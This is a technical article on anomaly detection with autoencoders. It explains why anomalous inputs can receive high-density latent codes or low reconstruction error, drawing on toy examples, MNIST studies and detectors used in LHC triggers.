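# Anomalous inputs in high-density regions of autoencoder latent spaces, and scores that combine latent likelihood with reconstruction error

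## Autoencoders as anomaly detectors and their two scores

Anomaly detection is the task of identifying inputs that do not belong with the rest, such as a fraudulent payment or a cut in the weave of a carpet. In most applications, nobody has a useful collection of anomalies, because they are rare and costly to produce deliberately, and new ones may not resemble earlier ones. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) describes the usual solution, which is to learn a model of normal data alone and treat large deviations from it as signs of an anomaly.

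An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. An anomaly is an OOD input that a detector should flag. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car that encounters a Chinese traffic sign after its recogniser was trained on European ones. Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly slightly differently, as any point where the density of normal data falls below some threshold. The two definitions differ on rare but genuine normal inputs. If the normal data are cats, a dog is OOD, while a LaPerm, a rare cat breed, is in-distribution. A density threshold may well flag both.

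### The autoencoder

An autoencoder is a neural network that copies its input to its output through a narrow middle. It has two halves. The encoder E maps an input x to a short list of numbers z = E(x), the latent code. The decoder D maps a code back to an input, D(z). The space of all codes is the latent space, and it usually has far fewer dimensions than the input. The reconstruction error is the size of what the copy gets wrong, in most work the squared length of the residual:

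‖x − D(E(x))‖²

Training adjusts the weights of the encoder and decoder to minimize the average reconstruction error over the normal training inputs. It needs no labels, because each input is its own target.

The code is kept short because a flexible enough network could learn to copy anything if the code were as long as the input. With a short code, the network can copy well only by exploiting regularities in the training data. The compression can be severe. Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge*, train an autoencoder that compresses simulated sky maps of 1,424 by 176 pixels into eight numbers.

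Principal component analysis is the linear version of an autoencoder and is much older than neural networks. It finds the k directions along which the data vary most, keeps the coordinates along those directions as the code, and drops the rest. As Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) point out in *Machine Learning*, a reference chapter for particle physicists, this choice also minimises the average reconstruction error, which then equals the total variance along the dropped directions. The reconstructions all lie on a flat k-dimensional surface, whereas a neural autoencoder can learn a curved surface that follows the data. The set of all outputs its decoder can produce is the decoder range, which many papers call the learned manifold.

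### Two scores and what they assume

An anomaly score is a number that should come out higher for anomalies than for normal inputs. A trained autoencoder supplies two.

Reconstruction error is the obvious score, since training already computes it. Using it assumes that anomalies reconstruct badly, because the network is trained to copy only normal inputs. The second score is −log p(z), where p is a probability density that describes the codes of normal data and z = E(x) is the input's code. The value p(z) is called the latent density or latent likelihood. The score is high where normal codes are scarce, so using it assumes that anomalies get rare codes.

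The training objective enforces neither assumption. The loss covers only normal inputs. It rewards accurate reconstruction of them but doesn't constrain where the encoder maps an anomaly or how well the decoder reconstructs it. If anomalies reconstruct badly or land in empty parts of the latent space, that is a by-product of training, and experiments are needed to show how reliably it happens.

### Where the latent density comes from

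The codes of a plain autoencoder follow no distribution fixed in advance, as *Adversarial Anomaly Detection using Gaussian Priors and Nonlinear Anomaly Scores* (2023) notes, so somebody has to fit a density to them after training. The common choices are these:

- A single Gaussian. One computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the training codes and scores a new code by its squared Mahalanobis distance, (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ), which measures distance from the mean in standard deviations and allows for correlations. Half of this number plus a constant is the Gaussian's negative log density, so the two rank inputs identically. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, who apply the same formula to the states of a reinforcement-learning agent, add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ when the matrix is hard to invert.
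- A Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several Gaussians, for codes that fall into clusters.
- Nearest neighbours. The distance from z to its k-th closest training code stands in for density: it is small where normal codes crowd together. Kernel density estimation is a close relative that places a small bump on every training code and adds the bumps up.
- A normalizing flow, an invertible neural network f that turns the codes into standard Gaussian noise. The density at z is the Gaussian density at f(z) times the absolute determinant of f's matrix of derivatives, which corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around z.
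- The fixed prior of a variational autoencoder.

Neighbour and kernel methods are more practical on codes than on raw inputs. Ruff and colleagues note that the number of samples classic density estimators of this kind need for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension, so they can handle a code of eight numbers but not an image of a quarter of a million pixels. Duarte and colleagues think a single Gaussian describes an ordinary autoencoder's codes poorly, and they favour a flow.

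A variational autoencoder (VAE) goes about things in the opposite order: the designer chooses the density first, and training pushes the codes to fit it. The chosen density, the prior, is nearly always a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every latent dimension. For each input the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ per latent dimension, the network draws a random code from that small Gaussian, and the decoder reconstructs the input x̂ from the draw. The training loss has two terms:

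Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + β · ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's Gaussian is from the prior. It is zero exactly when every μⱼ is 0 and every σⱼ is 1. The weight β balances the two terms. This balance is delicate because a KL term of zero for every input would mean the codes carried no information about the inputs.

With the prior in place, no separate fit is necessary. The negative log density of the prior at μ is half the squared distance of μ from the origin, plus a constant. *The Dark Machines Anomaly Score Challenge* (2021), a comparison of methods on simulated collider data, therefore tests the radius from the centre of the latent space as an anomaly score alongside the reconstruction loss. *Autoencoders on FPGAs for real-time, unsupervised new physics detection at 40 MHz* (2021) considers two other scores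 computed from the encoder's output alone: the KL term, and the number of the encoder's standard deviations separating μ from the origin. It avoids scores that depend on a random draw because the same event could be accepted on one pass and rejected on the next.

### Testing a detector

In the laboratory, researchers usually test these detectors on a labelled dataset, such as the MNIST handwritten digits, which have ten classes. They train the autoencoder on one class, treated as normal, then score held-out images from all ten, treating the other nine as anomalies. They repeat this with each class as the normal one and average the results. A common variant treats one whole dataset as normal and a different dataset as anomalous.

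This test uses labels only for evaluation, so it is easy to run and repeat, but it favours one kind of anomaly. Ruff and colleagues distinguish semantic anomalies, such as a dog among cats, from low-level ones, such as the cut carpet. They note that a dog with cat-like fur can be closer to a given cat, pixel by pixel, than some breeds of cat are to each other. A detector that does well on digits may therefore do badly on carpets, and vice versa.

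A score only ranks inputs, so deciding which ones are anomalous also requires a threshold. With no anomalies to tune on, the threshold has to come from normal data. One can choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, say 5%, and set the threshold at the score that 5% of held-out normal inputs exceed. *Latent Cluster Separation as a Regularizer for Lifelong Anomaly Detection* (2026), which studies detectors that retrain as their data change, uses a simpler rule and sets the threshold to the largest reconstruction error on the most recent training data. This rule produces few alarms, but it lets a single odd training example determine the threshold.

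To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs flagged at every threshold. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that anomalies usually score lower than normal inputs.

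FPR95 evaluates a detector at a single threshold, the one that lets 95% of normal inputs pass. It is the share of anomalies that also pass, so lower is better. FPR stands for false positive rate, with normal inputs counted as positives. Dai and colleagues instead count anomalies as positives, so their false positive rate is the share of normal inputs a detector flags. They also average the detection rate only over false positive rates between 0.1% and 5%, the range they consider of practical interest for detecting anomalies in science. AUROC gives most of its weight to thresholds outside that range.

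### Where such detectors run

The best-documented autoencoder detectors in service are at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Proton collisions there produce 40 million events a second, too many to store, and a fast electronic filter called the trigger discards most of them within microseconds. Physicists traditionally write trigger rules for the signatures they expect, so the trigger may permanently discard unexpected kinds of events.

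The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) describes two detectors added to CMS, one of the LHC's large experiments. Both are trained on zero-bias data, meaning collisions recorded without any selection. CICADA feeds raw energy deposits in the calorimeter to a small network trained to imitate the score of a larger autoencoder. AXOL1TL is a VAE whose inputs are particles and jets that the trigger has already reconstructed. In 2024 it ran only its encoder and scored each event by Σⱼ μⱼ², a pure latent-density score under the fixed prior. *Testing a Neural Network for Anomaly Detection in the CMS Global Trigger* (2023) explains that this shortcut is for speed. During 2024 the two algorithms kept more than four billion collisions, almost 740 million of which no other part of the hardware trigger would have recorded, and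 each decision took 50 to 80 nanoseconds. The collaboration acknowledges that both favour crowded, high-energy events, which the ordinary triggers typically catch anyway.

In 2025, CMS changed AXOL1TL's score to squared reconstruction error, Giacalone (2026) reports in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*. At the same total rate, the new version catches more of most simulated benchmark signals than the old one, but it also gained a new feature extractor, so the improvement cannot be credited to the score alone. ATLAS still runs only the encoder in the hardware stage of its own anomaly detector, GELATO, because the chips lack room for more, and follows it with a second autoencoder in software. GELATO's hardware stage currently accepts one event a second, with a target of 500. Even the target amounts to one collision in 80,000, and AUROC is almost uninformative about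 performance at such a low acceptance rate. Cohen, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Chopping and distilling variational autoencoders for real-time anomaly detection*, find no consensus on whether it is better to shrink such a detector by keeping only the encoder or by training a small model to imitate the full one.

CMS also uses reconstruction error on stored data. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes a search for heavy particles that decay into two jets. A VAE is one of five methods in the search, and each method keeps the 1% of events it scores as most anomalous. None found a deviation above three standard deviations. The VAE would have scored high-mass events as anomalous merely because they are rare, the same problem as with LaPerm, so the analysts let its threshold vary with mass.

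Results are more modest in the cosmology challenge of Dai and colleagues, where entrants must detect sky maps simulated under different physics without having seen an example. The autoencoder baseline scored 0.131, which is roughly the average share of such maps it caught. Random guessing scored 0.013, and a method based on the power spectrum, a standard hand-built summary of how matter clumps at each scale, scored 0.214.

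CMS could swap one score for the other because they measure different things, and each misses inputs that the other may catch. An encoder that compresses has to give many different inputs the same code, so an anomaly's code can fall where normal codes are densest. A detector that uses only latent density will accept that anomaly as normal, even if its reconstruction is poor. A decoder that reconstructs normal inputs well may also reconstruct some anomalies well, which Mittag and colleagues list as the main limitation of autoencoder detectors. A detector that uses only reconstruction error will accept those anomalies, even if their codes lie far from any normal code.

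## How anomalous inputs receive high-density latent codes

An encoder that compresses must give some different inputs the same code, because neural networks are continuous functions and no continuous function from a space to one with fewer dimensions is one-to-one.

A linear encoder computes the code z = Wx, where W is a d × n matrix, n is the number of input dimensions and d is the number of code dimensions. Adding a vector v to the input changes the code by Wv, so two inputs share a code exactly when their difference v satisfies Wv = 0. If the rows of W are linearly independent, these differences form a space of n − d dimensions. For example, if such an encoder turns 784 pixels into 16 numbers, the input can change in 768 independent directions without affecting the code.

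A nonlinear encoder behaves the same way near any input x, with W replaced by the Jacobian, the d × n matrix of the code's derivatives with respect to the input. Where the Jacobian has full rank (its rows are linearly independent), the implicit function theorem implies that the inputs near x that share its code form a smooth surface of dimension n − d. This surface may curve, and where the rank is lower, even more inputs may share a code.

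Latent density depends on an input only through its code, so it stays constant along the surface of inputs that share a code, however far that surface runs from the normal data. Pixel values between 0 and 1 confine 784-pixel images to a cube, but the cube's diagonal is 28 units long, so the surface can still extend a long way. Most images on the surface are meaningless patterns that no detector will ever receive. Counting dimensions therefore shows that an anomaly can get a normal code, but not how many of the anomalies that occur in practice do.

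### A point with the densest code

The smallest example has two input dimensions and one code dimension. Suppose the normal data are points (x₁, x₂) whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviations of 3 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂. Principal component analysis keeps the direction of greatest variance, so the encoder is E(x) = x₁ and the decoder is D(z) = (z, 0). The codes of normal data follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 3, which is densest at z = 0.

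The point A = (0, 5) lies 50 standard deviations from the mean in the second coordinate, so normal data will never produce it. Its code is 0, which has the highest latent density. The latent score, z²/18 plus a constant, therefore ranks A as more normal than (3, 0), an ordinary point. No threshold on this score can flag A without flagging practically every normal input.

The latent score can do worse than chance on a whole population of anomalies. Suppose their second coordinate is 5. If their first coordinate varies as it does in normal data, the latent score cannot separate them from normal points, and its AUROC is 0.5. If their first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 3, their codes cluster near the peak of the latent density, and the AUROC falls to about 0.2. Anomalies that vary less than normal data in the directions the encoder keeps will tend to receive higher latent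 likelihoods than normal data.

Reconstruction error has no trouble with A. The decoder returns (0, 0), so the squared error is 25, against an average of 0.01 for normal points. This holds for any anomaly a that shares a code z with a normal input x. The decoder has only one output for that code, and by the triangle inequality

‖a − D(z)‖ ≥ ‖a − x‖ − ‖x − D(z)‖

If the normal input reconstructs well, the anomaly's reconstruction error is at least roughly its distance from the normal input.

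The same inequality helps distinguish two reasons why codes coincide. A shares its code with the normal point (0, 0.05) because the encoder has discarded the coordinate in which they differ. Codes can also coincide because the inputs are alike. Suppose a process other than the normal one produces the point (0, 0.25), which also has code 0. About one normal point in eighty lies at least as far out in the second coordinate, so no score could flag this point reliably. When inputs share a code, a large residual indicates discarded information, while a small one indicates that the inputs are close, at least by the distance that the reconstruction error measures. For images that distance is a crude guide, as the dog with cat-like fur illustrates.

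### What training leaves undecided

A gets the code 0 because the encoder puts no weight on x₂. This is the best choice for reconstructing the normal data, but the training loss enforces it only weakly. With the encoder z = x₁ + 2x₂ and the same decoder, the average squared error on normal data rises by only 0.04, compared with a total data variance of about 9. This encoder gives A the code 10, more than three standard deviations from the centre, so a latent-only detector would flag it.

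If x₂ had been exactly zero throughout training, both encoders would have the same loss. Pixels near the corners of MNIST images are like this, since they are black in practically every digit. Weights attached to an input that is always zero get no gradient from it, so they keep their random starting values unless the designer adds weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all weights towards zero. An image with bright corners will then have its code shifted by an arbitrary amount, and the code might land in the dense region or far outside it.

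Where an anomaly's code lands depends on how the anomaly differs from normal data. Training tends to suppress the encoder's response along directions in which normal data vary only a little, because responding would waste capacity. Along directions in which normal data don't vary at all, the response depends on initialization and regularization. An encoder can therefore map some kinds of anomaly into the high-density region and others far outside it.

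### A curved example

In the example of point A, the inputs that share a code lie on vertical lines. When the normal data follow a curve, the lines of equal code change direction along it. In *Anomaly scores for generative models*, Šmídl, Bím and Pevný (2019) draw a number z from a Gaussian centred on 0.5 and set x = [z², z] plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate, so the points scatter around an arc of a parabola. They map several scores over the plane, including the latent density at the encoder's output. This density is too high in areas away from the arc, which they attribute to "the many-to-one relation of the encoder".

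An ideal encoder minimises reconstruction error by sending each input to the nearest point of the curve, so inputs that share a code lie on a line perpendicular to the curve. At z = 0.5 the curve passes through (0.25, 0.5) in the direction (1, 1), and the perpendicular there runs through (−0.75, 1.5). This point is 1.41 units from the curve, 14 times the standard deviation of the noise, yet its code is 0.5, which has the highest latent density. Šmídl and colleagues use the picture to motivate a score that combines latent density with reconstruction error. It illustrates the mechanism clearly but is limited evidence for it, since they built the data to have this shape.

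### High density where no normal code lies

In both examples the anomaly's code falls among the codes of normal inputs. A latent density can also be high where there are no normal codes, because it describes those codes poorly. In *Resultant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) use two round clusters of normal points, centred on (3, 3) and (−3, −3), each with a standard deviation of 1 per coordinate. They fit a linear VAE with a one-dimensional code and the usual Gaussian prior. The encoder projects the points onto the diagonal, and the normal codes form two clumps, near −0.95 and 0.95. The prior peaks at 0, in the gap between them. The point (0, 0) is more than four standard deviations from both clusters, but its code is 0, where the prior density is about 1.6 times its value at the centre of either clump.

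A better density would fix this. Li and colleagues replace the prior with the actual distribution of normal codes, which reduces the problem. This doesn't help with A, because normal codes are most common at 0, so any accurate density will be highest there.

In a high-dimensional latent space, even a prior that fits the normal codes well has its highest density in a region that contains almost none of them. Samples from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions have a length of about 10, and the density at the origin is e⁵⁰ times the density at that length. An input whose code lies near the origin therefore gets a far higher density than normal inputs do.

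*Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) points out that densities in an autoencoder's latent space depend on the encoder as well as on the data. Whenever an anomaly has a low density in one representation, there is an equivalent representation of the same data in which its density is not low. For instance, converting a standard Gaussian variable to its percentile gives a uniform variable. A value six standard deviations above the mean then has the same density as the mean, although the conversion loses no information.

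### Where the codes land in trained autoencoders

Direct evidence from trained networks comes from measuring where the codes of OOD inputs land. Indirect evidence comes from poor detection by a latent-only score, from which one infers that the codes of OOD and in-distribution inputs overlap. This inference is weak, because a poorly fitted density can produce the same result even when the codes are well separated.

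In *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022) trained nineteen autoencoders on MNIST that differ only in the number of latent units, starting from two. They fed the networks ten sets of 70,000 images with random pixels. The average brightness of these sets ranged from 0.13, which matches MNIST, to about 0.87. With few latent units, the decoders turned the noise into images that look like real digits, though which digits varied from network to network. With more units, the decoders produced characters that are not in MNIST.

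Agarwala and colleagues argue that many OOD inputs must have the same codes as real digits, since the input space is so much larger than the latent space. Their measurements concern the opposite case, noise whose codes lie elsewhere. They inferred the distance between codes, rather than measuring it, by computing the Jacobian of the decoder followed by the encoder at each code and comparing its eigenvalues. They reason that nearby codes must have similar eigenvalues. For many of the noise sets, the average eigenvalue differed clearly from that of real digits, even where the reconstructions looked like digits, so they conclude that those codes lie far from real ones.

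Two codes can be close and still have quite different Jacobian eigenvalues. A small change to a non-symmetric matrix can change its eigenvalues a lot. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) has eigenvalues 0 and 0, and changing its lower-left entry to 0.01 makes them 0.1 and −0.1. The networks also use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, so the Jacobian jumps at the borders between regions where different units are active. Similar eigenvalues wouldn't prove that codes are close either. The study makes it plausible that different networks map random noise to different places in latent space, as one would expect if training doesn't determine the response to such inputs. It doesn't establish what share of these inputs receives high-density codes.

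Li and colleagues measured this more directly for VAEs. They trained one VAE on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and another on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They computed the density under the prior for the codes of normal images and of OOD images, which were MNIST digits for the clothing model and SVHN house numbers for the photograph model. The OOD codes did not have lower density than the normal codes in either pair, so the prior did not work as a detector. A score like the Σⱼ μⱼ² that CMS's AXOL1TL used in 2024 relies on the same prior, although AXOL1TL's data are very different.

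On the clothing model, however, a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the codes shows the digits well apart from the clothes. t-SNE keeps neighbours together but distorts distances, though a second mapping method gives a similar picture. This suggests that the digits receive high density there more because the prior fits the codes poorly than because digits and clothes share codes, and that a density fitted to the normal codes could recover much of the difference between them.

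Huang, He and Lui (2024), in *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood*, also trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, with a 100-dimensional code. They plot histograms of the codes' lengths, which determine their density under the prior, and the two datasets partly overlap. They say an encoder makes "many-to-one" errors when it places OOD and normal inputs close together, and observe that a continuous decoder then turns the anomaly's code into something like a normal input, so the reconstruction error is large. The histograms show only that the lengths overlap, and two codes of the same length can point in opposite directions. The overlap is therefore a much bigger problem for a score based on the prior than for one that measures distance to actual normal codes.

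The latent codes of anomalous inputs can look abnormal as a group even when each code has high density. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) tests whether the VAE codes of whole datasets look Gaussian. Every OOD dataset failed, and its codes were more correlated than those of normal data. A detector can use this to reject a batch of inputs, but it reveals little about any single input. If an encoder sent every anomaly to the origin, the group would fail a normality test, but each code would have the highest possible density.

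### Compact training and the digits 8 and 9

Designers often train autoencoders to make normal codes compact, so that anomalies will stand out. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, predict that as the representation becomes more compact, anomalies also move towards the normal groups. They reason that an ideal autoencoder projects every input, including anomalies, onto the set of normal data.

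They tested the prediction on MNIST with four different choices of normal digits. A convolutional autoencoder compresses each image to a code of nine numbers. Its weights then stay fixed while a second, smaller autoencoder learns to reproduce that code. Comparing the code before and after the second autoencoder shows which way it moves. They trained 16 configurations on reconstruction alone and 16 with an added objective, Push and Pull, which makes the network undo artificial perturbations of normal inputs.

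With Push and Pull, all 16 configurations moved the anomalies closer to the normal groups on each of four measures. The median distance from an anomaly to the nearest group's centre fell by 2.4% to 21%. The normal groups also shrank, by 1.1% to 10%, so a fairer measure is each distance divided by the radius of the nearest group, which fell by 2% to 13%. Under plain reconstruction training, 14 of the 16 configurations moved the same way on all four measures, but only slightly, with the median distance changing by between −2.7% and +1%.

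The effect has the same direction in all 16 configurations, and with Push and Pull it is large enough to affect a detector that measures distances in units of the normal spread. But all 16 use the same dataset, so they are weaker evidence than 16 independent replications would be. The figures are also relative changes, so they don't show how many anomalies end up inside a normal group.

An analysis of individual digits comes closer to answering that. Yamaç and colleagues treat 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits, a task taken from *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025). For each image they record the whole network's reconstruction error and how much the second stage changes the code. A large change means that the code doesn't resemble the normal codes on which the second stage trained. They set a threshold for each measure so that the two tests together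 flag about 5% of normal images. The table gives the share of each anomalous digit that each test flags, averaged over 12 runs.

| Anomalous digit | Image error flags | Change in code flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 32.5% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 12.3% | 57.6% | 39.6% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 44.4% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 82.7% | 12.9% | 16.5% |
| 6 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 36.4% |
| 8 | 87.6% | 12.4% | 11.7% |
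| 9 | 10.1% | 4.9% | 87.0% |

The digits 3 and 8 behave like point A. Roughly 87% of them have codes that pass as normal, yet most reconstruct badly. Yamaç and colleagues explain that the first encoder removes whatever distinguishes an 8, and what remains is close to the code of a 5. No test on the code can use the removed information.

Images of the digit 9 also get codes that look normal, but they reconstruct well too, probably because a handwritten 9 can differ from a 4 or a 7 by a single short stroke. Images of the digit 1 reconstruct well but often get codes that look abnormal, which is the reverse of the pattern for 8.

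This experiment tests codes by their reconstruction error inside the latent space, and a density fitted to the same codes might flag a somewhat different set of images. The experiment still provides the most informative direct evidence available, because it tracks individual images of natural-looking anomalies and measures how often their codes pass the test.

*Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) forces the normal codes into a small region chosen in advance and aims to fill that region as completely as possible. An OOD input then gets a normal-looking code if it lands anywhere in the region. Where normal codes fill the region evenly, latent density can't separate OOD inputs from normal ones, so the detector has to rely on reconstruction.

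### Feature collapse in classifiers

In classifiers, the same problem is called feature collapse. A classifier's encoder turns an input into features, from which a final layer predicts the class. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, use the term for an encoder that maps in-distribution and OOD inputs to the same place in feature space. To illustrate it, they train a network to separate two Gaussian clusters in the plane, then pass a grid of unrelated points through it. The features of the whole grid collapse onto a single line, and one point that starts far from both clusters ends on top of one of them.

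Training pushes classifiers to discard information more strongly than it pushes autoencoders. A classifier can separate two clusters using only an input's position along the line that joins them, so it can discard everything else. An autoencoder must keep enough information to reconstruct its normal inputs.

In the deep kernel learning models that van Amersfoort and colleagues study, the training objective also pulls features together. A neural network computes the features, and a Gaussian process makes predictions from how similar the inputs' features are. Late in training, the part of the objective that measures fit to the data settles at a constant, which leaves log |K + σ²I| to minimise, where K is the matrix of similarities between the training inputs' features and σ² is the noise variance. The determinant shrinks as the features become more alike. An autoencoder's reconstruction loss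 contains no such term.

They propose making the encoder bi-Lipschitz, so that the distance between two codes stays between a fixed fraction and a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. The lower bound prevents different inputs from sharing a code, so no encoder whose code has fewer dimensions than its input can satisfy it over the whole input space. Huang and colleagues use a weaker condition, which they call co-Lipschitz. It requires that inputs whose codes fall within a small ball lie apart by at most K times the ball's diameter plus an allowance k. An encoder for 784-pixel images always meets this condition with k = 28, the diagonal of the unit cube, but that guarantees nothing, because the condition is useful only when k is smaller than the gap between anomalies and normal data. The encoder in the example of point A fails the condition for every K and k, because the points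 that share a code form an infinite line.

In the 2021 paper, with CIFAR-10 as normal data and SVHN as anomalies, one deep kernel method had an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it. Another rose from 0.876 to 0.958. These gains can't all be attributed to the constraint, because the unconstrained models used a different network architecture and were about two percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10. The results are also indirect evidence, since they are detection scores and not positions in feature space.

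Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, found that adding a reconstruction term to a classifier's loss did not prevent collapse. In toy problems, features that were irrelevant to the classes could still vanish completely, and OOD detection did not improve. Bi-Lipschitz constraints did reduce collapse and improved detection on simple datasets, but they brought no significant gain on harder ones such as CIFAR-100, so less collapse does not always mean better detection. The reconstruction result indicates that training an autoencoder to rebuild normal inputs does not by itself ensure that it keeps the features that would reveal an anomaly.

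Ordinary performance measures don't detect this problem. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) trains small networks on a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents and finds that networks with the same test accuracy can differ in whether their features collapse. Similarly, an autoencoder's reconstruction error on normal data gives little indication of where the encoder maps anomalies.

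### How much evidence there is of each kind

Direct evidence for autoencoders is scarce, and most of it comes from small images. Only the per-digit analysis by Yamaç and colleagues counts how many individual anomalies get codes that pass as normal. The VAE studies show the weaker result that a fixed prior often fails to separate OOD codes. Outside images, *Learning High-Quality Latent Representations for Anomaly Detection and Signal Integrity Enhancement* (2025) measures the overlap between the codes of valid and invalid high-speed signals by clustering all the codes and counting how many fall into the wrong cluster. It uses this measure to compare training methods, so it is better evidence about how to reduce overlap than about how common overlap is.

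Indirect evidence is easier to find, because almost any comparison of scores supplies some, but it is mixed. One source is ablations of combined detectors, in which researchers remove one half of the score. Another is *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in NSL-KDD Using β-VAE* (2026), which finds that scores based on the latent space do about as well as reconstruction error on a standard collection of network traffic records. *Hunting for "Oddballs" with Machine Learning* (2026) looks for unusual exoplanets in the spectra of starlight filtered through their atmospheres. Its detectors did better on an autoencoder's codes than on the raw spectra at every level of noise, so compression evidently removed more noise than signal.

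These successes are consistent with the mechanism, because the many-to-one argument concerns only the directions the encoder discards. An anomaly that differs from normal data along directions the encoder keeps will get an unusual code. The successes do rule out the idea that anomalies usually collapse into the dense region regardless of the data.

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) proposes a simple, direct check, which is to withhold part of the training data, retrain the network without it, and verify that the withheld inputs do not collapse onto the codes of the remaining data. Applied to an autoencoder, this check would measure how often a latent-only detector misses one known kind of novelty. It would not cover kinds that nobody has thought to withhold.

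## Why reconstruction error alone misses other anomalies

In the two-dimensional example, the normal points have standard deviations of 3 and 0.1, and the autoencoder keeps only the first coordinate. The point B = (30, 0) has code 30, which is ten standard deviations from the centre, so a latent-only detector flags it at any sensible threshold. But the decoder turns 30 back into (30, 0), so the reconstruction error is zero. Normal points have a little error because their second coordinate is never exactly zero, so reconstruction error ranks B as more normal than all of them.

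A reconstruction threshold that accepts 95% of normal points accepts every point with x₂ between −0.196 and 0.196, whatever the value of x₁. Reconstruction error would therefore have an AUROC of 0.5 on anomalies near x₁ = 30 with the same x₂ noise as normal points.

B lies in the decoder range. An input's reconstruction also lies in that range, so the residual is at least as long as the distance from the input to the range. Only inputs near the range can therefore have a low error, but being near it doesn't guarantee one. If a = D(c) for some code c, the error is zero only when the encoder maps a back to c, or to another code with the same output. Training enforces this round trip only for the codes that normal inputs produce. How far it keeps working beyond them depends on the network, but can be determined exactly for linear networks.

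### Zero error at any distance

In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes prove that principal component analysis reconstructs some inputs perfectly at any distance from the training data. The core of the argument goes back to work by Bourlard and Kamp in 1988. Suppose the data have mean zero, and let V be the n × d matrix whose columns are the d directions of greatest variance. The columns are perpendicular and have length 1, so VᵀV is the identity matrix. The encoder computes z = Vᵀx and the decoder computes Vz. Pick any d numbers c and let a = Vc. Then

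D(E(a)) = V Vᵀ V c = V c = a

and the error is zero whatever c is. The distance from a to a training point x is at least the distance between their codes, which is at least ‖c‖ − ‖Vᵀx‖. There are finitely many training points, so one of them has the longest code. Making c longer than that by δ puts a at least δ away from all of them.

A trained linear autoencoder need not learn V itself. At the global optimum, its encoder matrix is MVᵀ for some invertible d × d matrix M, and its decoder matrix is VM⁻¹. Their product, decoder times encoder, is still VVᵀ, so the proof carries over. Bouman and Heskes also cover data with a nonzero mean. The best bias terms subtract the mean before encoding and add it back after decoding, which only shifts the surface of perfect reconstruction so that it passes through the mean.

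The proof assumes that the training data contain no anomalies and that training has succeeded completely, so neither cleaner data nor longer training would help. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) point out that reconstructing outliers is consistent with the training objective, which doesn't penalise it.

### Beyond the data in a ReLU network

A ReLU unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. As long as no unit switches between the two, the whole network is an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. Along any straight line leading away from the data, each of the network's finitely many units switches only finitely often, so the network stays affine after the last switch.

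Bouman and Heskes illustrate this with normal points on the diagonal, x = t(1, 1), and one hidden unit. The encoder can be z = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + b), with b large enough that the unit is on for every normal point, and the decoder can return (z − b)/2 in both coordinates. The network then reproduces t(1, 1) exactly for every t above −b/2, including values far larger than any in the training data. Below −b/2 the unit is off, so the output is constant and the error grows as t decreases.

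An affine network reconstructs distant inputs well only if its affine map is close to the identity in the direction leading away from the data. Otherwise the residual grows at a constant rate with distance. Training makes that rate small near the data but rarely zero. Suppose the network in the running example returned 0.99x₁ instead of x₁. The average squared error on normal data would rise only from 0.01 to 0.0109. The residual for B would be 0.3, three times the noise in the second coordinate, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag it. The point (15, 0), five standard deviations out, would have a residual of 0.15 and still pass. So a trained network still has a blind spot, but it doesn't extend as far as the exact result for linear networks implies.

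Bouman and Heskes trained small networks that compressed two-dimensional data to a single number. They mapped the reconstruction error over the plane and marked the areas where it fell below 0.1. With ReLU units and one Gaussian cluster, an area well outside the data had a lower error than much of the area the normal points occupy. In the opposite direction, the encoder and decoder no longer matched, but the error was still low. Data scattered around a parabola gave even larger low-error areas.

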